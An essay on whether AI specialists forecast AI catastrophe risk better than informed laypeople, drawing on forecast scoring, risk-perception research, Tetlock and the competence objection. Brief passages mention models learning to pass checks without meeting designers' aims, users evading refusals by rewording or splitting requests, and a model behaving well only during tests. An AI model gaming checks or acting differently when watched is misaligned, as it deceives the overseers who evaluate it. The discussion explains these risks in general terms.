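# Whether AI experts are better judges of AI risk than informed laypeople

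## What is being compared and how a risk judgement is scored

The competence objection holds that laypeople know too little about artificial intelligence (AI) to judge what harm it may do, so the judgement should rest with people who understand the technology. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on residents' control over AI systems in public space, lists this among three recurring objections to public participation, alongside cost and the danger that organised interests capture the process. The objection depends on the empirical claim that specialists judge the risk markedly better than laypeople do, even laypeople who have had the time and the material to study it. The undisputed fact that laypeople start out knowing less is not enough to support that claim.

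Governments often act as if AI experts were better judges of AI risk. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, observes that officials tend to rely on the academics and business leaders who developed AI or invested in it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) would give some decisions to the public instead, which could include setting the safety thresholds a developer must meet before releasing a more capable model. How much risk is acceptable is a question of value, and *The urban right to AI* would leave it to residents, with experts working within the limits residents set. The competence objection concerns accuracy, so the question here is whether experts or laypeople judge more accurately what AI will do and how likely it is to cause harm.

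### Kinds of specialist, kinds of layperson

A specialist, or AI expert, is someone who trained or works in AI, which covers several quite different occupations. Machine-learning researchers design and study systems that learn from data. They know the methods firsthand, but most of them do not work on accidents, misuse or political institutions. AI safety researchers study how systems fail and how people might abuse them, so they have spent the most time on the risk itself. Many also entered the field because they were already worried about it. Company staff see systems before release and know what their employer plans to build next, but their income depends on those plans. AI policy researchers work on law, markets and how states behave, and some have never trained a model.

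Studies use "expert" for different mixtures of these people. The "AI experts" whose predictions Levermore (2023) scored were all machine-learning researchers who had answered a 2016 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts its questions to AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers together. In the same institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), "domain experts" were people with expertise in any of several threats to humanity, so an average over all of them is only partly a result about AI specialists. If machine-learning researchers predict the pace of progress well, that is weak evidence that company staff judge misuse well or that policy researchers can predict how a government would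 react.

Laypeople vary even more. A poll respondent answers within minutes, usually without preparation. An educated member of the public has general knowledge and perhaps some practice with numbers, but has spent no particular time on AI. A briefed citizen, such as a member of a citizens' assembly, has had days or weeks to study balanced material and a chance to question specialists. This is the informed layperson whom the competence objection has to exclude. Polls of people who have never considered AI risk cannot settle what a briefed citizen would think.

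Superforecasters are generalists, usually without AI training, who have earned the title through accurate short-range forecasts. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that they are defined by this measured accuracy and make up about 1.5% of a pool of volunteers who were already interested in forecasting. A superforecaster who beats a specialist therefore shows that AI training is not necessary for good judgement on that question, but not that randomly chosen people would do as well.

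The distinction matters because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares domain experts, superforecasters and a sample of educated members of the public, but not briefed citizens. The superforecasters come closest in one respect, since they spent four months exchanging arguments with the specialists, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed report on the tournament. This gave them the time and the access to specialists that a citizens' panel is supposed to provide, but they also had a forecasting talent that such a panel does not select for. Their results are therefore best read as a rough upper bound on how well informed laypeople would do, and the educated public's results as closer to a lower bound.

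### What goes into a judgement of AI risk

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% has made several judgements, whether or not they worked through them separately. The first is what AI systems will be able to do, and when. The second is how those abilities could cause harm, for example by helping somebody build a weapon, by letting a system escape its operators' control, or by slowly reducing human influence over important decisions. The third is how firms, states and users will respond as the danger becomes visible. The last is how probable a catastrophe is, given the other three.

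A specialist's training helps more with some of these questions than with others. Machine-learning researchers' expertise is most relevant to the first, and safety researchers' to the second. The third is largely about commercial pressure, regulation and human habit. An economist or a former civil servant may know more about these than either group, and a nurse or a teacher knows something about how institutions adopt new software in practice. Combining such considerations into a probability is a separate skill, which forecasting tournaments select for.

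Errors in the steps of a forecast also multiply. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that sufficiently capable systems arrive, a 20% chance that they then behave dangerously, and a 20% chance that nobody contains them, for a total risk of 2%. Another forecaster who doubles each figure arrives at 16%. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a prize competition, Bates estimated the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) at about 1.6%, but warned that a single average misleads when the conditional probabilities behind it are uncertain across several orders of magnitude.

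The parts also differ in how soon they can be checked. Forecasts of capabilities, such as whether a system will pass a test by a given date, can often be scored within a few years. Forecasts of how societies will respond take longer to score and are harder to word precisely. There is therefore more scored evidence on capabilities than on the other parts, and capabilities are where specialists have the strongest claim to know more. Specialists could be better than laypeople at forecasting capabilities without being better at forecasting what follows from them.

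### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

A forecasting question is resolved once its outcome is known, and from then on anyone can score the forecasts that people made on it. The usual measure is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. For yes-or-no questions Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives it as

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(p_n - y_n)^2$$

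where *N* is the number of forecasts, *pₙ* is the stated probability and *yₙ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 without knowing anything.

Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, the score they should expect is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Exaggerating and hedging both worsen the expected score. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) told weather forecasters who planned to beat the system by forecasting only zeros and ones that they would fool only themselves. His version of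 the score adds the squared error for every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2 and doubles every value on a yes-or-no question. Readers comparing scores across studies therefore need to know which version each study uses.

A single score combines two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events a forecaster gives a 70% probability happen. Discrimination is the ability to give high probabilities to events that occur and low ones to events that do not. Calibration is easy to achieve without discrimination. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes that this constant forecast is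 the only one that combines perfect calibration with no discrimination.

Siegert splits the score in the standard way: a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for resolution (a close relative of discrimination), plus a term for the uncertainty of the events themselves. One of his artificial examples shows how overconfidence in a single kind of case can make an expert score worse than someone who knows only the overall average. The event's true probability is equally likely to be 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%. The expert always knows the true probability and reports it, except when it is 55%, when they say 100%. They score about 0.215. Someone who said 30% every time, the overall average, would score 0.21, which is better because lower scores are better.

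The third term in the split does not depend on the forecaster. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes it as the general difficulty of the forecasting problem. For yes-or-no events, it equals the base rate times one minus the base rate, which is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and under 0.05 for events that happen one time in twenty. Because low scores are easy to get on rare events, two groups can be compared fairly only on the same questions, and a score means little without a baseline.

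Levermore's exercise shows how much a verdict on forecasters depends on the choice of baseline. He took 32 narrow milestones from the 2016 survey, judged that 10 had been reached by early 2023, and gave the researchers' median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. Guessing at random would score 0.33 on average and saying 50% throughout would score 0.25, so he concluded that the researchers had done fairly well. But saying 31% for every milestone, the share that came true, would have scored about 0.215. That comparison is harsh, because nobody in 2016 knew the share and because Levermore's method rounded the forecasts in a way that he thought unfair to the researchers. Even so, it suggests that the researchers had little ability to tell which of these milestones would be reached first.

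For quantities that change over time, analysts commonly use two baselines that require no insight. "No change" predicts that next year's value will equal this year's, and trend extrapolation predicts that the recent rate of change will continue. If the best system answers 40% of a test correctly and has gained ten percentage points a year, the first rule predicts 40% for next year and the second 50%. Either can be hard to beat, and the Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules do well when a question set contains many unlikely events that don't occur, or quantities that change slowly. If a specialist can't beat trend extrapolation, their knowledge of AI has not improved the forecast, even though it may be extensive.

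An aggregate forecast combines many forecasts into one, usually by taking their median or mean. It tends to be more accurate than a typical forecast in the group, though it keeps any error that all the forecasters share. With the Brier score and the mean, part of the gain in accuracy is arithmetic. Suppose two people forecast 50% and 90%. If the event happens, they score 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.13, while their mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it does not happen, their scores average 0.53 and the mean forecast scores 0.49. The mean forecast is 0.04 better in both cases. Comparing the median of a hundred specialists with one layperson's forecast therefore tests the effect of combining forecasts as well as the effect of expertise.

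### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

These scoring methods don't work for the question that matters most in the public argument, which is whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Forecasts on that question can't be scored for more than seventy years unless extinction happens sooner, and then nobody would be left to score them. Even if humanity survives to 2100, we would learn very little from the scores. A forecast of 1% would score 0.0001 and a forecast of 10% would score 0.01, which are both excellent scores even though the second forecast put the risk ten times higher.

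Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster's record on other questions cannot stand in for the missing score. Someone's skill at predicting elections, they write, is no reason to trust their forecast of an alien landing, and extinction through AI is too unlike past events for a record on those events to carry over. They also compare two hypothetical forecasters, one who always states the true probability and one who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates every risk smaller than 1%, some of them enormously. Even so, each would have to make roughly a trillion forecasts before there was a 95% chance that the first had the better Brier score.

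The trillion is so large in part because the two forecast different events, so chance differences in outcomes outweigh the small difference in skill. By a rough calculation, the number falls to the order of a hundred thousand if both answer the same questions, and to the order of a thousand if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. But there are not a thousand resolved questions about comparable rare disasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the XPT, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. In practice, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no one can tell from a record of this size who exaggerates small risks. It is nearly as hard to tell who understates them, unless one of the disasters happens.

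Every argument about who judges extinction risk better therefore rests on indirect evidence. Some of this evidence is about what the forecasters know, whether they agree with one another and what they stand to gain. The rest comes from substitutes for a score. For example, the XPT asked participants to predict each other's forecasts as well as the events. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that this was meant to require an understanding of the other side's position. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that rewarding forecasters for such predictions worked as well as ordinary scoring when researchers tried it on the effects of Covid-19 policies. They doubt that it works for AI extinction, because the method assumes that more effort makes forecasts more accurate. When there is hardly any evidence to find, more effort may only make forecasts more alike.

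The remaining substitute is people's record on short-range forecasts, which has the advantage of being based on real outcomes. Its value depends on whether people who forecast well over two or three years also forecast well over fifty. Levermore looked for evidence on this in 2023 and found none either way.

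## The case for trusting specialists

Nobody can score forecasts of extinction, so people who would leave the judgement to specialists have to argue from what specialists know. The general form of this argument predates the debate about AI. Its best-known recent defender is the philosopher Jason Brennan, whose *Against Democracy* (2016) argues for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Tom Nichols, a scholar of national security, made a milder case in *The Death of Expertise* (2017).

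### The competence objection, premise by premise

Brennan starts from what he calls the competence principle. In the version quoted by Munn, who writes on voting rights for the young, it is presumed unjust to forcibly take people's life, liberty or property, or seriously harm their prospects, if an "incompetent deliberative body" made the decision, or if anyone made it incompetently or in bad faith. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, illustrates the idea with juries, including one that convicts a defendant because she is Romanian. That jury would have no legitimate authority over her, and there would most likely be a retrial. Brennan thinks voters resemble jurors because both exercise power over other people. In an interview, also titled *Against Democracy*, he compares the American electorate to "King Carl the Incompetent", a well-meaning king who passes laws at random, and describes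 the electorate as a similar king with 310 million heads.

A review from the Cato Institute describes two of his remedies. Citizens might have to pass an exam before they vote, as physicians must before they practise, or a council of knowledgeable people might be able to veto democratic decisions. Critics of citizens' panels on AI have in mind something close to the veto, in which the public may express its wishes but specialists can overrule it when it misjudges the danger.

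Applied to AI risk, the objection has four premises:

1. Decisions that could cost many people their lives should rest with people who are competent to make them.
2. Judging AI risk competently requires an understanding of how AI systems work and fail.
3. Laypeople lack this understanding, and a few days of briefing would not give it to them.
4. Specialists have it, and it makes their judgements of the risk markedly more accurate.

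Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made this argument bluntly on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023. He said that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible and that nobody in government could get the rules right, but that the industry roughly could. His version excludes civil servants and most academics as well as ordinary citizens.

Few people would reject the principle that competent people should make dangerous decisions. Brennan defends the general claim that specialists have better judgment. FEE, a free-market foundation, published a passage from a draft of his book in which he writes that on almost any topic "some people have superior judgment to others". He asks those who doubt that economists and political scientists know more than "your Aunt Betty and Uncle Bert" why they wouldn't shut down the universities. Nichols adds that experts make serious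 mistakes but are right far more often than laypeople within their own field. He concludes that citizens should listen to experts, but that elected leaders should still decide. A citizens' panel that questioned specialists carefully before voting would satisfy Nichols, though perhaps not Brennan.

The premise about briefing is harder to defend with Brennan's evidence because much of it concerns voters. He relies on election studies of political knowledge, according to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A voter among millions has little reason to study an issue, since one vote almost never changes the result. Someone on a panel of a hundred has much more influence, and the organisers provide the time and material to study the issue.

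Brennan replies that political participation and deliberation tend to make people "more irrational, biased, and mean", according to a summary of his book by GISME, an institute at Georgetown University. According to the Notre Dame review, active participants become "hooligans" who treat their opponents as enemies. If that also happened on a panel about AI, briefing and discussion would make its members worse judges. But this effect seems to require people who already belong to opposing camps, and citizens drawn by lot to study an unfamiliar technical question may not.

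Brennan's principle also gives critics of citizens' panels less support than they claim, because it requires only that a body be competent, even if another body is more so. Jurors, for example, need to follow a pathologist's testimony and notice when it is weak, but they don't need to know as much as the pathologist. A panel could therefore be competent enough to judge AI risk even if specialists judged it somewhat better. The principle can also count against specialists. If nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophe accurately, specialists aren't competent to do so either. The principle's ban on bad faith would also apply to specialists who shade their estimates to suit an employer.

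### Why expertise might count for more with AI

Specialists know things that bear directly on the risk, such as how developers make a language model. Developers first train the model to predict text, then repeatedly adjust it to produce more of the answers that human graders or automatic checks approve. Nobody writes down the rules the finished model follows. A specialist therefore knows that a model may learn to pass the checks without doing what its designers wanted. Someone who thinks of AI as a program that follows written instructions will look for the danger in a bad instruction, and may conclude that better instructions would remove the danger.

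Specialists are also better able to judge whether a demonstration shows a real capability. Suppose a company releases a video of its system repairing a fault in a large piece of software. A machine-learning researcher will ask how many attempts the system needed, whether a person picked the best one, and whether the solution was already in the training data. A system that succeeds once in fifty attempts can produce the same video as one that succeeds every time. A chatbot's silly mistake may also persuade laypeople that the technology is harmless, when the same model does far better with tools and more time. Company staff have a further advantage because they see systems that nobody outside has tested.

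Specialists are also more likely to know how safeguards fail. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have repeatedly got around the refusals by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), other people can retrain it until it stops refusing. A layperson who hears that a model "won't help anyone build a weapon" may dismiss that danger, while a safety researcher will want to know who tried to get around the refusals and for how long.

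This kind of knowledge may matter more for AI than for politics, where superforecasters earned most of their reputation. Most adults have followed elections, wars and diplomatic quarrels for years, so they know roughly how governments behave. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, a review by Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), mentions a 1987 study in which undergraduates rated the political riskiness of countries much as professional analysts did. Undergraduates without training in AI probably could not do the same for the weaknesses of different training methods. Political questions also tend to have base rates. A forecaster who knows nothing about a particular president can still look up how often presidents lose office in a given year. Few such rates exist for systems that nobody has built yet. On this view, Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts forecast poorly may not carry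 over to AI.

The comparison with politics is a good reason to expect specialists to be better at predicting what AI systems will be able to do, but a weaker reason to expect them to be better at judging the rest of the risk. The lack of a base rate handicaps specialists too, because they have no more past AI catastrophes to draw on than anyone else. Any forecast of catastrophe also depends partly on how governments and firms will react to the danger, and training neural networks doesn't teach people to predict that.

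Some of the knowledge is also easy to teach. A specialist can explain to a panel in an afternoon why it should ask how many attempts a demonstration took. But it takes years to develop a sense of which answers are plausible, and the panel would still depend on its witnesses for that.

### Lay and expert judgements of other hazards

Defenders of expert authority can also cite decades of research on how people judge more familiar dangers. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) formed 106 pairs from 41 causes of death in the United States. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. They chose the League's members to represent the best-informed citizens of Eugene, Oregon.

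Many of the errors were large. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League's members chose strokes. The students' average estimate was that accidents were about 25 times as common a cause of death as strokes. Lightning killed 52 times as many people as botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, but most people in both groups chose botulism. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that, overall, the students picked the right cause 71.3% of the time and the League's members 76.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The League's members were not significantly better than the students at estimating how many times likelier one cause was than the other.

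When Lichtenstein and colleagues asked other students to estimate the number of deaths directly, the students overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also gave relatively high figures for floods, tornadoes and accidents, and relatively low ones for diabetes, asthma and heart disease. News coverage is a likely reason. The local daily paper gave homicide about seven times as much space as all diseases together, although disease killed about 92 times as many people as homicide did. In a final experiment, the researchers described these biases and asked participants to avoid them, but the participants could not.

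This partly supports the competence objection. If people judge dangers by how easily they can picture them, films and news stories about AI probably distort lay estimates, and warning people about this bias may not help. But Lichtenstein and colleagues tested no experts, so their results cannot show that experts would have done better. They also gave participants no mortality statistics for the paired comparisons and only one reference figure for the direct estimates. A page of statistics would have corrected most of the errors, and the organisers of a citizens' panel are supposed to supply such facts.

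Slovic and his colleagues then asked 15 professional risk assessors, along with students and members of the League of Women Voters and of a business and professional club, to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from motor vehicles and smoking to surgery and nuclear power. Participants gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the others against it, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. *Rating the Risks*, an early account of this research, reports that 25 of the items had technical estimates of annual deaths. The experts' ratings followed those estimates closely. In the 1985 version of the results, which Wright and colleagues cite, the correlation with the estimates was 0.92 for the experts and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the three lay groups.

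*Rating the Risks* reports that the students' and League members' ratings could be predicted almost perfectly from how much they dreaded a hazard, how likely they thought an accident was to be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. The experts' ratings were unrelated to dread or to any of the other eight qualities the researchers measured, such as whether people chose the risk or could control it. The contrast was clearest for nuclear power, which the students and League members rated the riskiest of all 30 items and saw as involuntary, unfamiliar and catastrophic, while the experts rated it much lower. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) helped make such findings part of the standard view that experts judge hazards more accurately than the public.

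### Whether those experts were more accurate

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with laypeople and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate. Most of the studies had not measured accuracy. They showed that toxicologists or nuclear scientists usually rated a risk lower than the public did, and readers assumed that the experts were right. Wright and colleagues, restating the review, trace the accepted view to Slovic's 15 experts alone, and doubt that anyone could be an expert on mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans at once.

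They also question what the correlation of 0.92 measures. Slovic's group asked for ratings of "risk" and then compared the answers with deaths per year. The experts took the question to be about deaths per year. If the laypeople took it to include dread or lack of control, their lower correlations partly reflect a different reading of the question. The death estimates for some items were also doubtful. *Rating the Risks* says that those for nuclear power rested on uncertain inferences about processes that scientists did not fully understand. An expert who had read those estimates would give ratings that matched them, whether or not they were correct.

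Experts and laypeople also differ in ways other than expertise, which makes the comparisons even harder to interpret. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a Dutch study of the millennium bug, the feared failure of computers when the year 2000 arrived. Among the computer experts in the study, 93% were men and 88% were highly educated, compared with 63% and 41% of the laypeople. Sex and education are both related to how people perceive risk, so a difference in risk perception between the two groups may not come from the experts' knowledge of computers.

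Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, tried to run a fairer test by asking life insurance underwriters, who assess the risk of death for a living, and university students directly about frequencies of death. The underwriters did better on several measures, but by small margins. Both groups overestimated how likely people were to die of the conditions on the list, and both underestimated how much deadlier some conditions were than others. In a later review, the same researchers suggest that this is because trainee underwriters learn to agree with senior colleagues and, once trained, seldom find out whether a judgement was right, since a client may die twenty years into a policy.

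Thomson and colleagues found a clearer advantage among Turkish army helicopter pilots. They asked 36 experienced pilots and 28 trainees, all men with the same schooling, to rate the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident, such as power loss and lightning strikes. The experienced pilots' ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with how often the incidents happened, compared with −0.04 for the trainees. A correlation of 0.29 is low, partly because the pilots also considered how deadly each incident would be. The study also compared experienced pilots with beginners in the same profession, so it doesn't directly measure the gap between experts and the public. Still, it suggests that people can learn to judge uncommon dangers. After every accident, a committee investigates the causes and sends a report to all units, and the pilots discuss it. The experienced pilots judged danger more accurately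 but weren't more cautious. They were more willing than the trainees to take risks in hypothetical situations, such as flying in bad weather to catch a plane home.

Wright and colleagues explain the mixed record by arguing that experts judge well when the task resembles their daily work and they get usable feedback on past judgements. American weather forecasters have both, and their probabilities are very well calibrated. Feedback only helps people who pay attention to it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but they were no better calibrated than laypeople about how often certain hands occur. Where either condition is missing, Wright and colleagues expect experts to do about as badly as everyone else.

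### Without a fatality table

Slovic's experts could consult annual death counts, but there are none for AI catastrophe. If specialists rated it by deaths to date, as those experts seem to have rated other hazards, they would have to put the risk at zero. The public's way of rating nuclear power is in one respect more relevant to AI, because it gave weight to a disaster that hadn't happened. *Rating the Risks* attributes much or all of the gap between nuclear power's rating and its annual deaths to the possibility of a disaster. This doesn't mean the public's estimates were right. More than a quarter of respondents expected at least 100,000 deaths in a disastrous year, while the official reactor safety study estimated 3,300 immediate deaths in the worst credible accident, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. But the official figures came from a model of accidents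 that had never happened, and forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same weakness.

Other fields have had to estimate harm without a record of past cases. *Intuitive toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) acknowledges that even the best methods for assessing chemicals depend heavily on judgement, because toxicologists must infer the danger to people from experiments on animals. AI safety researchers similarly infer the behaviour of future systems from tests on current ones. Wright and colleagues recall that experts predicted the human toll of "mad cow disease" badly in the early 1990s, when British politicians used selected expert predictions to reassure the public. The scientists knew far more about cattle disease than the public did, but they had no earlier human outbreak to learn from.

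The two conditions for good expert judgement therefore hold for some parts of AI risk and not for others. A machine-learning researcher who expects a new training method to improve a model can often find out within weeks whether it does, which is a good reason to expect researchers to judge near-term capabilities better than laypeople do. Safety researchers get slower feedback by studying how people have broken safeguards, somewhat as pilots learn from accident reports. Specialists get no feedback on their estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. They may still estimate it better than laypeople because they understand the mechanisms, but neither the research on other hazards nor the premises of the competence objection establish that they do.

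A citizens' panel would therefore be foolish to overrule safety researchers on whether a safeguard has failed, just as the students in Oregon would have been foolish to dispute the mortality statistics. If the panel accepts the researchers' findings on such points, the competence objection can apply only to how the panel uses those facts to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The evidence that experts do better than laypeople is weakest for that estimate.

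## The case for a small or partial specialist advantage

Sceptics of expert forecasting can accept that specialists know far more about AI than laypeople, but they think this knowledge helps very little in estimating the chance of a catastrophe. They rely on research into when experience makes people good judges, and on the poor forecasting record of political experts. A more moderate view is that specialists judge some parts of the risk much better than laypeople and other parts no better.

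### When experience improves judgement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other professionals whose quick decisions impressed him. They expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The environment must offer cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the person must have had a lot of practice with those cues, with quick and clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, because infected infants show early signs and the nurses had seen many of them. A stock trader has no such cues, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would help predict it.

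Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers disagreed about experts because they studied different tasks. Those who studied decisions mostly looked at fields such as clinical psychology and found poor judgement, while those who studied thinking looked at fields such as physics and found skill. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of his review, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, livestock judges and insurance analysts develop expertise, while experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts perform poorly. The successful fields tend to have predictable outcomes, good feedback and objects that stay the same while the expert studies them. The lists are rough, however. Wright and colleagues later found that life insurance underwriters judged the frequency of deaths only slightly better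 than students.

AI catastrophe does not meet the condition of regularity, because no one has seen one and so no one knows which signs would come before it. Developers also replace their systems every few months, so a warning sign that was reliable in one generation of models may be unreliable in the next. AI does have some regularities, such as the tendency of models to improve when developers train them with more computing power, but these help predict capabilities rather than harm.

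The feedback condition is also unmet, and the feedback that does exist may mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. A model that behaves well only during tests could similarly mislead safety researchers. Each year without a catastrophe also seems to confirm the view of forecasters who expect none, even if one is coming later.

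Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Confidence earned on one task can carry over to another where the person lacks skill, because people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it rests on skill. A machine-learning researcher who is often right about which training method will work may feel just as sure about how a government will respond to an accident.

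Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but much of the case for AI risk is explicit argument. An astronomer can calculate that an asteroid will hit the Earth without ever having seen an impact. Safety researchers can also explain step by step how training might produce a model with the wrong aims, and others can check the steps. However, the astronomer has a tested theory that yields a number. AI has no comparable theory, so a researcher who goes from "this could happen" to "I put it at 5%" is relying largely on intuition, and the conditions do apply to that estimate.

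### Tetlock's test of political experts

The best-known evidence that specialists forecast poorly comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Over about two decades, he collected predictions from 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review by Jason Collins, reports that most had a doctorate and that they averaged 12 years of experience. A typical question asked how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

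*Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) gives the total as 82,361 forecasts, whereas *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives about 29,000. The larger figure probably counts each of the three outcomes separately.

Tetlock asked the experts for forecasts in their own fields and in others, and compared these with forecasts from non-experts and simple rules. In Tschoegl and Armstrong's summary, the experts barely outperformed informed non-experts, if at all. Dan Gardner and Tetlock report in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) that the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models were more accurate than all the forecasters.

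Gardner and Tetlock conclude that extra knowledge stops improving political and economic forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. They call the predictive value that doctorates and professorships add beyond that level "disconcertingly close to zero". Armstrong reached a similar conclusion in 1980 from about a dozen small studies. If AI catastrophe is as hard to predict as the events Tetlock asked about, laypeople who have read seriously about AI for a few weeks might estimate its probability about as well as a professor.

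The experts differed mostly in how they reasoned. Tetlock used "hedgehogs" for those who applied one big idea to everything and "foxes" for those who combined many sources and doubted themselves. The foxes were more accurate. Experience and qualifications made no comparable difference, so a citizens' panel may learn more from an AI specialist's willingness to consider other explanations than from the specialist's job title.

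Later readers have drawn conclusions that Tetlock's book doesn't support. Kahneman and Klein took it to show that experts predict politics no better than untrained newspaper readers, because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. Tetlock disagrees. A follow-up, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), points out that the book did not show that experts do no better than chance. It adds that the book presented no data on forecasting beyond five years, and so did not show that such forecasting is futile.

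The study is also weak evidence about ordinary laypeople. Many of the non-specialists who matched the specialists were professionals forecasting outside their own field. The Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for unsophisticated forecasters, did far worse than the experts. Jason Collins says commentators rarely mention this result. Although undergraduates are not equivalent to a citizens' panel that has questioned witnesses for several days, their result is a good reason not to assume that anyone can match a specialist.

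Tetlock's choice of questions also limits his findings. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), noted that Tetlock left out questions that experts would have found too easy, which excluded the matters on which a field agrees. In Caplan's view, the book shows that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, not that they are wrong about their core findings. For AI, this argument supports specialists' authority on settled technical points but not their estimates of extinction risk, which are as controversial as anything Tetlock asked about.

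The experts also had little reason to try hard, since Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there was no public contest to win. But people forecasting outside their own field had no more reason to try, so low effort doesn't fully explain why specialists had so little advantage over them. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a political scientist, found the result unsurprising. In his view, experts know unusually many facts about a subject, but their training doesn't teach them a reliable way to turn facts into predictions. If he is right, a panel could get its facts from specialists without adopting their probabilities.

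### The argument from diversity

Some defenders of citizens' panels grant that each specialist may judge better than each layperson, but argue that a mixed group can still outperform a group of only specialists. Lu Hong and Scott Page published a mathematical version of this argument in 2004. In their model, people search for the best solution to a problem. Each person improves a solution in their own way until they get stuck, and the group then passes its best solution so far to anyone who can improve it further.

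Suppose there are four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Anna can get from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4, but she gets stuck at 3. Ben can only get from 3 to 4. If all four starting points are equally likely, Anna averages 3.5 points alone and Ben averages 2.75. Two people who search exactly as Anna does still average 3.5, because they get stuck in the same place. Anna and Ben together always reach 4, so Ben adds more to the group than a second Anna would, even though he is the weaker problem-solver.

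Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a random group from a large pool will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the pool's best performers. The conditions are that nobody ever makes a solution worse, that no one can solve the problem alone from every starting point, and that somebody in the pool can improve on any solution short of the best. The pool and the group must also both be large enough.

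The political theorist Hélène Landemore used the theorem in *Democratic Reason* to argue that including more people improves democratic decisions. One of her examples is the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a juror who grew up in a slum explains how people there use a switchblade, which casts doubt on the prosecution's account of the stabbing. The other jurors didn't know this, but they could see why it mattered once he told them.

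In 2014, the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both Hong and Page's theorem and its use in politics. She showed that the published statement was false without a further assumption and, more importantly, argued that the result is trivial. The theorem assumes that the people in the pool can always reach the best solution together, and a large enough random group will include everyone needed to do so. As the pool grows, the group of "best performers" comes to consist of copies of one person. Random groups also outperformed the best performers in Hong and Page's computer simulations, but Thompson attributed this to the well-known benefits of randomness in search rather than to diversity.

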